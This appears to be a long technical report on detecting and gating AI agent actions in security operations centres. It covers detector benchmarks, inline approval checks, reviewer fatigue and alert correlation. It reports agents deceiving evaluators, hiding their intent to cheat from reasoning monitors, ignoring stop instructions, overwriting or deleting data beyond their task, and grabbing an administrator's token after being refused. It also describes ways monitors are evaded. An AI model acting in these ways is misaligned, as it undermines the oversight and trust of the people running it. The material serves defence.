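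Long logs are also difficult to monitor. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a detector given the full log at once exceeded its model's context window and lost the beginnings of attacks. An attacker can also escape a monitor that reads each session separately by spreading the steps over several sessions. The monitor therefore needs to keep a short record of earlier warning signs for the same agent or user across sessions.

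### What ordinary security rules already catch

Many agent attacks leave the same traces as attacks by people. Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, matched public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion with rules it already ships. The table groups some of Elastic's rules by attack stage. The last column lists likely weaknesses, inferred from the account of the attack and from how such rules work.

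| Stage of the attack | What the rules look for | Where they may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset makes a server run the attacker's code | A data-processing program starts a command shell or download tool | Code can read local files without starting another program |
| The agents collect credentials | A search of environment variables or files that hold cloud keys | Installation scripts may do the same |
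| The agents use the credentials | Rapid reads of many cluster secrets, new service tokens, or an identity check from an unfamiliar network | The SIEM needs audit logs from the cloud and from the software that manages the clusters |
| The agents send commands and data through public services | Contact with an unusual domain, especially after a program encodes data | Popular services look ordinary |

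The first weakness would have mattered at Hugging Face, where a server exposed its credentials by reading its own files, about eleven and a half hours before the agents ran their first command on a production server. A rule that alerts on unexpected new programs would probably not have fired until that command.

Elastic worked from published reports, tested its alert-grouping tool with mock data, and does not claim complete coverage. Its mapping therefore shows that relevant rules exist, but not that they would have fired. Still, Hugging Face's own tools did raise signals during the attack. An organisation with good endpoint, cloud and cluster logs probably already has most of what it needs to detect an attacking agent controlled by an outsider.

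Elastic also lists habits that may reveal an AI attacker, such as repeating a command that has already worked or following a skilled step with a malformed one. It recommends using these habits to help analysts interpret an alert, since they do not prove an attack.

An organisation's own hijacked agent is harder to catch with these rules. When an agent exports customer records through an approved database tool, it may not start a shell or read a credential file. The database log shows a permitted account making a permitted query. To recognise the theft, a detector needs the user's request, the query's arguments and the text the agent read beforehand.

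Ordinary detection rules can catch such an agent once it reaches outside its approved tools, if the organisation keeps those rules on. Elastic advises against exempting every process that a trusted agent starts. Its rules for stolen credentials and unusual connections stay active even when the parent program is an approved coding assistant.

### Organising detections with ATLAS and OWASP

A SOC with hundreds of detection rules needs to know which attacks they cover. Many SOCs already label each rule with a technique from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers operate. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists the main risks in software built around agents. The labels below are one reasonable way to apply all three.

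| Detection | ATLAS technique | OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content, then a secret, then a new destination | LLM Prompt Injection, Unsecured Credentials | Agent Goal Hijack |
| An agent uses an MCP server whose code has changed since approval | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| The same instruction spreads from one agent's messages to another's | LLM Prompt Self-Replication | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
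| An agent turns off logging although nothing it read told it to | No close match | Rogue Agents |

The last row has no close match because ATLAS describes what attackers do, and a misbehaving agent may have no attacker behind it. An organisation that used only ATLAS could overlook that kind of incident. However, ATLAS gives more detail about attacks, and its entries fit the way a SOC already labels its other rules.

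A technique label on a detection rule shows only that somebody wrote a rule for that technique. Uber's researchers drew on MITRE and OWASP to build a framework of 17 agent attack techniques, then tested their detector against all of them. It caught all five attacks that tried to bypass security controls but only one of five that abused permissions. A coverage chart would have marked both groups as covered. The SOC should therefore add to each label the date of the rule's last test and the number of attacks it caught.

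### How detectors perform in tests

The table gives results from 2026 tests. "Harmless work flagged" is the false-positive rate, the share of normal sessions or tasks that set off an alert.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks detected | Harmless work flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's two-stage monitor (Li and colleagues) | ADR-Bench: 42 attacks, 260 harmless tasks | 67% | 0% | 18.5 seconds on average |
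| Uber's two-stage monitor (Li and colleagues) | AgentDojo: 38 attacks, 55 harmless tasks | 100% | 5.5% | 18.5 seconds on average |
| LlamaFirewall (Li and colleagues) | ADR-Bench, as above | 19% | 15% | 93.8 seconds on average |
| LlamaFirewall (Li and colleagues) | AgentDojo, as above | 97% | 38% | 11.4 seconds on average |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 (Abbasi and colleagues) | AgentDojo: 2,294 hijacked sessions, 392 harmless | 90% | 17.3% | Scored after the session |
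| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Abbasi and colleagues) | AgentDojo, same sessions | 88.3% | 3.8% | Scored after the session |
| Five general trace rules (Kekatos and colleagues) | AgentDojo: 1,931 successful attacks, 123 harmless runs | 70.1% | 29.3% | First alert before the harmful call in 52.4% of attacks |
| Decoys and input checks (*AgentShield*) | AgentDojo, commercial models | 90.7–100% of successful attacks | 0 of 485 tests, on one model | Immediate once the agent touches a decoy |

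LlamaFirewall, an open-source tool from Meta, caught 37 of 38 attacks on one benchmark but 8 of 42 on another, so a buyer who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions that includes harmless work designed to look suspicious. The choice of model also affects results.

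Some high scores may come from peculiarities of the test data. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a program that only searched for those phrases would score almost perfectly. They also trained several classifiers on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than chance. One of these classifiers had scored almost perfectly when they both trained and tested it on AgentDojo.

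Uber's ADR-Bench, which simulates a company environment, is a more demanding test, though Uber built both the benchmark and the detector that did best on it. The detector raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but its true false-positive rate may not be zero. At a rate of 1.1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 260.

In the same study, avoiding false alarms meant missing more attacks. Removing the first screening stage and sending every task to the slower model raised detection from 67% to about 80%, but the detector also raised two false alarms and the average delay grew to 28.1 seconds. Detection rose because the screening stage had been clearing real attacks before they reached the slower model.

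Results from daily use are rarer and more informative. Over more than ten months at Uber, analysts judged 34% of the alerts that reached them to be real and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. Many of the false alerts came from agents working on large, complicated codebases. The analysts judged only the alerts they received, so these figures do not measure how many attacks the system missed.

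### When attackers adapt

Most published tests use attacks written without knowledge of the detector. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations and found only one that tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Detectors usually catch fewer attacks when attackers adapt, and the size of the drop depends on what the detector relies on.

Detectors that rely on surface features can fail almost completely. Abbasi and colleagues changed one feature of the text that an attacker controls, and detection by one of their classifiers fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could make their payment rule classify an attacker's account as familiar, and the rule then missed 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept an account as familiar only if it came from a lookup the agent had made itself. This stopped every version of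 the attack they tried and caused no extra false alarms, but it would fail if an attacker controlled the system that answered the lookup.

Monitors that judge an agent's actions may be harder to evade, because the attacker still has to carry out the harmful action. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a language model rewrote traces that a monitor had caught, and only a small minority then escaped detection. However, the test edited stored records, and a live attacker could choose a different plan, so the result probably overstates the monitor's strength. An organisation can limit the damage from evasion by keeping its exact rules and thresholds private and combining detectors that use different evidence.

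### Written reasoning and internal activity

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about deceiving their evaluator, and a monitor could have read this. But a model can act without writing down its intentions, and training can make this more common.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed much of the cheating.

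The finding concerns cheating during training and does not show how often agents hide an attack. Even so, it gives a SOC good reason never to cancel an alert about an agent's actions because its reasoning looks innocent. A stated plan to steal a password should still trigger an immediate alert. Organisations that buy a model can also ask whether its developer penalised the content of its reasoning during training.

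A second source of evidence is the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. In principle, these are harder for an attacker or a model to disguise than written text. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes MindGuard, a research system that uses the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output, to detect poisoned tools. Its average precision on this task, a measure of how well it ranked attacks above harmless cases, was 94 to 99%.

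Some AI developers, including Anthropic, have interpretability teams that work on making models' internal activity readable to people. Most other organisations cannot do this. A company that rents a model through an API receives its output but cannot inspect the network. It must either rely on the provider's monitors or run an open-weight model on its own hardware and build a monitor for it. Tool calls and their effects will remain the main evidence in most SOCs.

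### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on the share of calls that are harmful (*p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-positive rate (*f*).

*precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose 10 of the example organisation's million daily calls are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls. It would raise an average of 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. If each takes ten minutes to review, the alerts would take 168 analyst hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

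Abbasi and colleagues show the same effect with attacks 2,000 times as common. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, one of their classifiers still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The problem does not show up in most published tests because attacks make up much of their data, from 16% to 86% in the evaluations Abbasi and colleagues reviewed.

For half its alerts to be real, the example organisation's detector must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless call in 100,000. No benchmark in the table has enough harmless work to measure a rate that low, but the organisation can measure it on its own traffic because nearly all of its calls are harmless. If a new rule ran silently for 300,000 calls, which takes a little over seven hours, and flagged nothing, its false-positive rate would very likely be below one in 100,000, at least for the kind of work done that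 day.

A second stage of checking helps more than small improvements to the first. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 8.6 true alerts and 20 false ones remain. About 30% of the remaining alerts would be real, and analysts could review all 29 or so in under five hours. The two stages together would catch 85.5% of harmful calls, because each one misses some.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so that the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless call that the first flagged than any other harmless call. That may be wrong if both stages are language models reading the same trace. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 209 alerts would remain, only 4% of them real, and reviewing them would take 35 hours. Independence is more plausible when the stages use different evidence. For example,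 Uber's second stage can check a tool's source code, and its detection rate fell from 67% to 57% without that ability.

Harmful calls are unlikely to be independent either. If the ten calls belong to one attack, the detector may recognise all of them or none. It could then average 9.5 true alerts a day by catching every call in 19 attacks and missing every call in the twentieth.

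## Checking actions before they run

A detector that reads logs raises its alert after a tool call has run, which is too late when a single call does all the damage. An inline check holds each call until software or a person approves it. The check runs outside the model, so it applies whatever the model outputs.

An instruction in the agent's prompt offers no such guarantee. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports of Claude Code committing code despite a written rule never to do so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

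### The steps of a check

The most detailed public description of an inline check is a specification called AARM, which Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer table, then tries to email customer data to an outside partner. An AARM system would handle the email in five steps:

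1. **Intercept.** It holds the call and puts it into a standard form, with the tool, the arguments, and the identities of the agent and user.
2. **Gather context.** It looks up the user's original request, the session's earlier calls and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.
3. **Apply policy.** It first tests the call against hard limits, such as a ban on deleting the production database, which no context can override. It then applies rules that depend on the session.
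4. **Decide.** It allows, refuses, alters or defers the call, or asks a person.
5. **Record.** It writes a signed receipt with the call, the context, the rule and the outcome, so that an investigator can tell if anyone has changed the record.

One of Errico's session rules would refuse this email. In plain words:

```
if   the tool sends email
and  the recipient is outside the company
and  the agent has read personal data in this session
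then refuse
```

The agent has permission for both the query and the email, and only the combination is suspicious. But the rule would also stop a support agent in the example organisation from reading a customer's record and then replying to that customer. A usable version would have to check whether the recipient is the customer in the record.

| Decision | What happens to the call | Example |
|---|---|---|
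| Allow | It runs unchanged | Querying sales figures for a sales report |
| Refuse | It does not run, and the agent receives the refusal | Emailing customer data to an outside partner |
| Alter | It runs with safer arguments | Exporting 100 records instead of 5,000 |
| Ask a person | It waits for approval | Deleting records after a user asked to clean up test data |
| Defer | It waits for missing information | Changing a credential outside the usual maintenance hours |

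When a check alters a call, it should notify the agent, which might otherwise treat a result limited to 100 records as the full set. Errico requires a call to be deferred when a rule needs information that the session lacks, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. Any call that depends on the deferred one also waits. If the information does not arrive in time, the deferred call is refused by default.

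AARM also recommends measuring how far an agent has drifted from its task. Software turns the request and each action into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates:

*distance = 1 − cosine similarity(request, action)*

In Errico's example, a user wants help preparing for a client meeting, and the agent moves by plausible steps from the client's emails to confidential strategy documents. The distance between the agent's actions and the user's request should grow along the way. Measuring this distance would be less useful against an attacker who changes only the recipient of a report, because the action would still closely resemble the request.

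Errico reports no tests of a working system, so AARM has no published detection rate, false-refusal rate or measured delay. *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026) describes a certification process in which an AI agent interviews the vendor about each requirement and requires a document or screenshot for every "yes". People then review the result. Three companies had passed by April 2026. Airia (2026), a vendor that announced its own certification in August, put the total at fewer than ten. A certificate is evidence that a product has the required functions, but not of how many attacks it stops. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that now maintains AARM, includes benchmarks in its working group's plans.

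### Where to put the check

The location of a check determines what information it can use and whether an agent can get around it.

| Location | What the check can use | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, the conversation and every tool call | Start a script that contacts a service directly, or alter the framework if it has write access |
| Tool gateway | Tools, arguments and results, plus the user's request if the agent's program passes it on | Run a local command or connect directly, unless the firewall forces all tool traffic through the gateway |
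| Identity provider | The agent, the user and the permission requested | Reuse a token that is still valid, or find another credential |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network addresses | Act through another machine or a permitted cloud service |

Enforcement is weakest in the framework, which has the most context, and strongest in the operating system, which has the least. A check in the operating system can block a connection to a known hostile address, but it cannot tell whether an email matches the user's request. Errico therefore concludes that operating system checks cannot meet AARM's requirements by themselves and recommends them as a second layer.

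AARM recommends credentials limited to a single operation, although it does not treat the identity provider as a separate location for checking actions. An identity provider normally checks an agent when it issues a token and is not involved in the calls that follow. If every payment needed a new token, the provider would check each payment before it ran.

An organisation that runs agents on its own machines can put the main check in the tool gateway, have the framework send the gateway the user's request, and use the firewall to block routes that bypass the gateway. If an agent runs on a vendor's computers, the organisation depends on the vendor to offer a check before each tool call. If the vendor offers none, the organisation can still check the agent's requests when they reach its own applications.

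### How much delay a check adds

Suppose a task takes 200 calls, a rule takes 50 milliseconds and a model's judgement takes two seconds.

| Check | Calculation | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on every call | 200 × 0.05 s | 10 s |
| Model judgement on every call | 200 × 2 s | 400 s |
| Rule on every call, model judgement on the riskiest 20 | 10 s + 20 × 2 s | 50 s |

At 30 calls a minute, the task would take 400 seconds without any checks. Having a model judge every call would add another 400 seconds, and the mixed design would add 50. At one call every three minutes, the task would take ten hours, so either delay would be trivial. Asking a person about all 20 risky calls would add 100 minutes if each answer took five minutes.

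The mixed design works only if it picks the right 20 calls, because a harmful call among the other 180 is checked only by the rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to choose. The system allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and undo. Other calls go to a model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The quick stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls by Anthropic's employees, which would be 17 in a task of 200.

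A slower check can examine a command's effects as well as its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of the changes. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and 95% of decisions took no more than 6.4 seconds. Two commands had unrequested side effects: a deployment tool overwrote a source file, and a database update deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic check had allowed both because each command was exactly what the user had requested.

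### How often automatic checks are wrong

Anthropic's second stage cut the share of harmless calls wrongly refused from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in a small set of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

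*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a harder test. The researchers gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files or restarting services. The requests often left out limits that the benchmark enforced, such as whose files the agent could delete. The products' automatic checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex.

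The checks missed actions mainly because they lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that neither the request nor any tool's output had stated. When the researchers added a sentence stating those rules, the share of the 132 actions that the checks missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks refused legitimate work less often. Stronger checking models gave no such improvement for Codex or Qwen Code. When the agents themselves received the sentence, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

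The researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, and few users would state the limits so precisely. But an organisation can write many of these limits once, in the agent's registry entry, and have the gateway add them to every session. For example, a support agent's entry might allow the agent to change only tickets in its own queue.

### Asking a person

Human approval suits actions that do immediate and permanent harm, but people who see many requests stop examining them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more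 prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the automatic check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so a database administrator would probably do better than they did. The decline over a session is still a warning. The example organisation's 1,000 risky calls a day would give two reviewers 500 each, and even at a minute per call their attention would probably fade. To limit each reviewer to 50 calls a day, the organisation would need 20 reviewers, or it would need to cut the risky calls to 100 a day for the two it has.

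Letting people set rules in advance may not help if they choose to be asked each time. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. They received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. An organisation should therefore use "never" wherever it already knows it would refuse the action.

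Approval rates can rise for reasons other than carelessness. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for code by GitHub's Copilot agent rose 9.1 percentage points over time, but better code or a different mix of reviewers might explain some of the increase. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. Approval counts are therefore a poor measure of attention. Occasionally planting a request known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did, measures attention directly.

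Several other changes can make approval more careful:

- Ask about a plan before asking about its steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.
- Show the effect, such as "deletes three tables", beside the command.
- Build the approval screen from the intercepted call. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made them show something other than the action that would run.
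- Treat silence as a refusal, and send urgent requests to a second reviewer before time runs out.
- Do not turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that they may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working.

### When the checker fails

If the checker crashes or takes too long, the organisation can let calls continue (failing open) or hold them (failing closed). An attacker who can overload the checker can then act unchecked if it fails open, or stop every agent if it fails closed. In the example organisation, a five-minute outage would hold up about 3,500 calls if the checker failed closed.

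AARM forbids failing open, which means letting an action run when its check fails. Yang and colleagues show how this rule can block legitimate actions, in an experiment meant to test a stronger checking model. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of checking, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Missed actions fell from 10 of 24 to one, but wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 among 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks.

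An organisation can avoid much of this disruption by keeping a copy of its fixed rules in the gateway. If the model that judges risky calls fails, the rules can still allow reads of non-sensitive data and changes that are easy to undo, while holding payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The gateway should mark every call the model did not judge, so that somebody can review it later. Security tools that isolate machines need a separate route, or a broken checker could prevent the response to an attack.

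### Prevention or detection

Thyaga Vasudevan of Skyhigh Security prioritises controls that act before execution over detection. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) likewise object that monitoring intervenes only after harm. They also think human approval creates bottlenecks, and would put more effort into testing agents before deployment.

The opposing argument is that nobody can write a policy against every harmful sequence of permitted actions. In *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) cite research in which apparently harmless tools became dangerous in combination, and they describe monitoring and limits on tools as complementary. Tests in *Sapien* support them. When attacks used tools that the task required, rules that took account of earlier steps stopped about twice as many of them as a fixed list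 of allowed tools did.

AARM includes the session's history in the check. This closes part of the gap, but the check then has the same problems as a detector and must finish within seconds. AARM also works mainly within one session. Errico acknowledges that it only partly covers attacks that spread between agents and cannot fully prevent harm from poisoned long-term memory.

An organisation can make a check that runs before execution stricter than one that only raises alerts, because most agents simply try another way when a call is wrongly refused, while a false alert takes up an analyst's time. The exception is where a wrongful refusal is expensive, such as when it makes a payment late.

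This favours moving effort towards inline checks for actions that are hard to undo, but not by cutting detection, because only later analysis can join evidence from several days, sessions or agents. Detection also finds harmful sequences that nobody foresaw, and the organisation can then write new inline rules for them.

### Sending refusals to the SIEM

Each refusal should reach the SIEM in the same format as a completed call. Suppose support-agent-0417 exports 5,000 customer records and two seconds later tries to email them to an outsider:

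```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:14:09.120Z",
  "agent_id": "support-agent-0417",
  "delegating_user": "j.ortiz",
  "session_id": "session-88213",
  "tool": "email.send",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient_domain": "partner.example",
    "attachment_rows": 5000
  },
  "result": { "status": "not_run" },
  "policy_decision": {
    "outcome": "deny",
    "rule": "external-email-07",
    "reason": "recipient is not the customer in the record",
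    "refusals_in_a_row": 1,
    "refusals_in_session": 1
  }
}
```

AARM recommends sending such events within seconds but does not require it for basic certification, so buyers should ask for it. The SIEM should store every refusal without raising an alert for each one, because at Anthropic's false-refusal rate of 0.4%, the example organisation would have 4,000 false refusals a day, or two per agent.

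Repeated refusals are more informative than single ones. Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if nobody is available. A SOC could start with the same limits, but the number of alerts depends on what agents do after a refusal. If a harmless agent that is wrongly refused has a 10% chance of being refused again on each new attempt, 40 of the 4,000 wrongful refusals would lead to three in a row. At 50%, 1,000 would. The SOC should measure this chance on its own traffic before it turns on the alert.

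What an agent does after a refusal also matters. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a gate that refused one agent seven times as the agent tried to clear a lock on a calendar. The agent used every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A rule that flags a change of credentials after a refusal could have fired well before the seventh attempt.

An organisation could raise an alert in these cases:

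- **One refusal**, if the agent broke a hard limit, used a credential that belongs to someone else, or tried to change its logging or the check itself.
- **Two refusals for the same target**, if the agent changed its credential or tool between them.
- **Three refusals in a row or 20 in a session**, whatever the targets.
- **Refusals of several agents for the same unfamiliar destination within an hour**, since they may have read the same planted instructions.
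- **A sudden end to all refusals**, since the check may have stopped working.

The alert should also list the calls that ran after the first refusal, because one of them may have reached the same target by a route the check allowed.

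## Combining agent alerts with the rest of the centre's alerts

An agent that keeps trying to get past a refusal may only be persistent, or an attacker may be directing it. The evidence that shows which is true is often outside the agent's trace, in login records or on the machine where the agent runs. A SOC can find it quickly only if alerts about agents arrive in the same place as its other alerts and identify the same accounts, machines and sessions.

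### Three ways to connect the tools

Suppose the example organisation buys a tool that monitors its agents' traces. The organisation could copy every record into the SIEM. Analysts could then join any tool call to any login, and run a new rule over old records when they learn about a new kind of attack. If the SIEM charged $3 per gigabyte, the short events for a million calls would cost $12 a day, and the full context would cost $600 a day.

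The organisation could instead send only the tool's alerts, each with a link back to the trace. A thousand 4 KB alerts a day add only 4 MB. The weakness of this design is that another system may detect the problem first. If the EDR software raises an alert about an agent whose calls all looked normal, the SIEM has no agent record to match it with, so an analyst has to search the tool by hand. The links also stop working when the tool deletes its old traces.

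A third option is to buy one supplier's combined platform. Microsoft announced one in September 2026 that joins its SIEM and threat protection, according to *Reimagining the SOC for the agentic era in Microsoft Defender* (Lefferts, 2026). *Microsoft named a Leader in the first-ever Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Lefferts, 2026) reports that by December the research firm Gartner had published its first ranking of integrated SOC systems, with Microsoft among the leaders. Google Cloud's reference design for agent-based security work includes Google's SOC platform, threat intelligence, managed MCP servers and platform for building agents. An organisation that adopted all of it would depend on one company for the agents, their tools and the monitoring, and a stolen administrator account might reach all three.

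| Design | Cost | Delay | Context | Dependence on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records to the SIEM | $12 to $600 a day in the example | Log delay, then the wait for a SIEM rule | Analysts can join any agent record to any other record | Moving to another SIEM means rewriting the rules |
| Alerts with links | Almost nothing in the SIEM, but the tool still has to store the traces | The tool's own detection time, then forwarding | The SIEM has only the calls that raised an alert | The tool's supplier holds the evidence |
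| One combined platform | Depends on the contract | No transfer between products, but rules may still run on a schedule | Best for the supplier's own products, while other companies' agents need connectors | Highest, because one supplier holds the records, rules and response tools |

In *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a post on the blog of the SIEM supplier Splunk, Baez recommends collecting an agent's authentication, session and behaviour records, and using a session or trace identifier to join logins, tool calls, policy decisions and approvals into one timeline. Cisco, which owns Splunk, promotes Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different suppliers find each other and hand over work without a custom connector. A2A could make it easier to replace one supplier's agent, but it would not translate the organisation's detection rules for another SIEM.

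For most organisations, the best choice is probably to send the SIEM the short events and the monitoring tool's alerts but not the full text. At $12 a day, the short events cost little compared with an analyst's time. A combined platform can work the same way if it lets the organisation export its raw records in an open format such as OCSF. Before signing a contract, the organisation can send a harmless test call through the product, time how long the record takes to appear, and check that the agent, user and session fields are still there.

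### One incident from three alerts

In the example organisation, support-agent-0417 has exported 5,000 customer records, and the inline check has blocked its attempt to email them to an outside partner. Three more systems now raise alerts, but none of the alerts is serious enough to page anyone.

| Time | Source | What happened | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:31 | Agent monitor | The check refused a second attempt to reach the same partner, after the agent switched from email to a file-sharing tool | Medium |
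| 10:17:05 | Identity provider | The agent's credential logged in to the data warehouse from a network address it had never used | Medium |
| 10:21:40 | EDR | A program on the agent's machine read a file of cloud keys | Medium |

The SIEM has to work out that all three alerts concern the same agent, which each system identifies differently. The agent monitor uses support-agent-0417, the identity provider uses an account number, and the EDR software records a machine and a local account that 20 agents share. The agent registry can link the first two names if each entry includes the account number. For the EDR alert, the SIEM has to trace the program back to the session that started it, or it might attribute the alert to the wrong agent.

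Server clocks also have to be synchronised. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) warns that software can assemble a convincing but false sequence of events from servers whose clocks are wrong.

Next, the SIEM removes duplicates. The agent monitor and one of the SIEM's own rules may both report the same two refusals, and the EDR software may send five alerts because one program read five files. With the login, that makes eight alerts about three events. The SIEM can merge alerts that share an agent, session, target and type of activity within ten minutes, and count how many it merged. Without this step, an incident could look serious just because one product sent repeated alerts about it.

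The SIEM then adds the agent's registry entry, so an analyst can see at once that a support agent has no reason to read cloud keys. It should also look up approved changes, because the unfamiliar address would be harmless if an administrator had moved the agent to another machine that morning.

A simple rule can then set the severity:

```
for each agent, over the last ten minutes:
    score = 0

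    for each source that has raised an alert:
        take its most severe alert
        add 10 if low, 30 if medium, 60 if high

    if score > 0 and the agent can read sensitive data:
        add 10

    if any alert is critical, or score >= 90:
        page the on-call analyst
    otherwise, if score >= 60:
        put the incident at the front of the queue
```

The support agent can read customer data, so its score is 40 after the refusals, 70 after the login and 100 after the EDR alert, at which point the SIEM pages someone. An agent without access to sensitive data would still score 90 after three medium alerts from different sources. A critical alert, such as the use of a decoy credential, pages someone by itself.

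The analyst should receive one page with the three events in order, a link to the trace, the owner's name, and the halt command. If nobody acknowledges it within five minutes, the system should page a second person. During the July intrusion, Hugging Face's software probably joined the right signals but did not raise their severity enough to page the on-call team.

Waiting for the third signal means that just over seven minutes pass between the first alert and the page, enough time for the agent to make about 214 more calls at 30 a minute. The organisation could use the score of 70 to trigger a mild, reversible step, such as blocking further exports, while it waits for more evidence.

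### False matches and slow attacks

In return for the delay, the rule produces very few pages by coincidence. Suppose each of the three sources raises 200 false medium alerts a day, spread evenly over 2,000 agents. Each agent then receives 0.1 a day from each source, and ten minutes is 1/144 of a day. If the alerts are independent, the expected number of chance matches between all three sources is:

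*2,000 × 3 × 0.1³ × (1/144)² ≈ 0.0003 a day*

At 600 false alerts a day, the centre would receive about one false page every nine years. Pairs of false alerts would put fewer than one incident a day at the front of the queue.

Real alerts are not independent, so the number of false pages will be much higher. A software update can change an agent's network address, start new programs and cause refusals at once, on every machine that installs it. The organisation should expect most false pages to follow its own changes, which is another reason to connect the SIEM to the change records.

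An attacker who pauses between steps can also stay outside the ten-minute window. The attacker in the Sysdig case paused for about an hour. A second rule could match the same three sources over 24 hours. By the same calculation, it would produce about six chance matches a day, which is few enough to put in the queue but too many to page someone for.

Splunk sells a version of this method under the name risk-based alerting, which adds up minor findings about one user or machine until they pass a threshold. Baez proposes extending it to agents by raising an agent's risk score when it uses a new tool, requests broader permissions, accesses sensitive data or contacts an unfamiliar destination. He presents this as a concept and reports no results, so an organisation would have to set the weights from its own past incidents.

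### What an AI triage agent does

Correlation reduces the queue, but many SOCs have too many alerts to begin with. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many of them leave nearly half uninvestigated. AI triage agents take over the first round of investigation. The agent receives an alert, searches for related records, uses each result to choose its next search, and then closes the alert or passes it to a person.

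Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for a university's SOC. When an alert involved a suspicious outside address, the agent checked the address against threat databases and searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it. It then matched that machine to a device and the device to its owner, and drafted a report. Analysts had previously done this by copying values between browser tabs.

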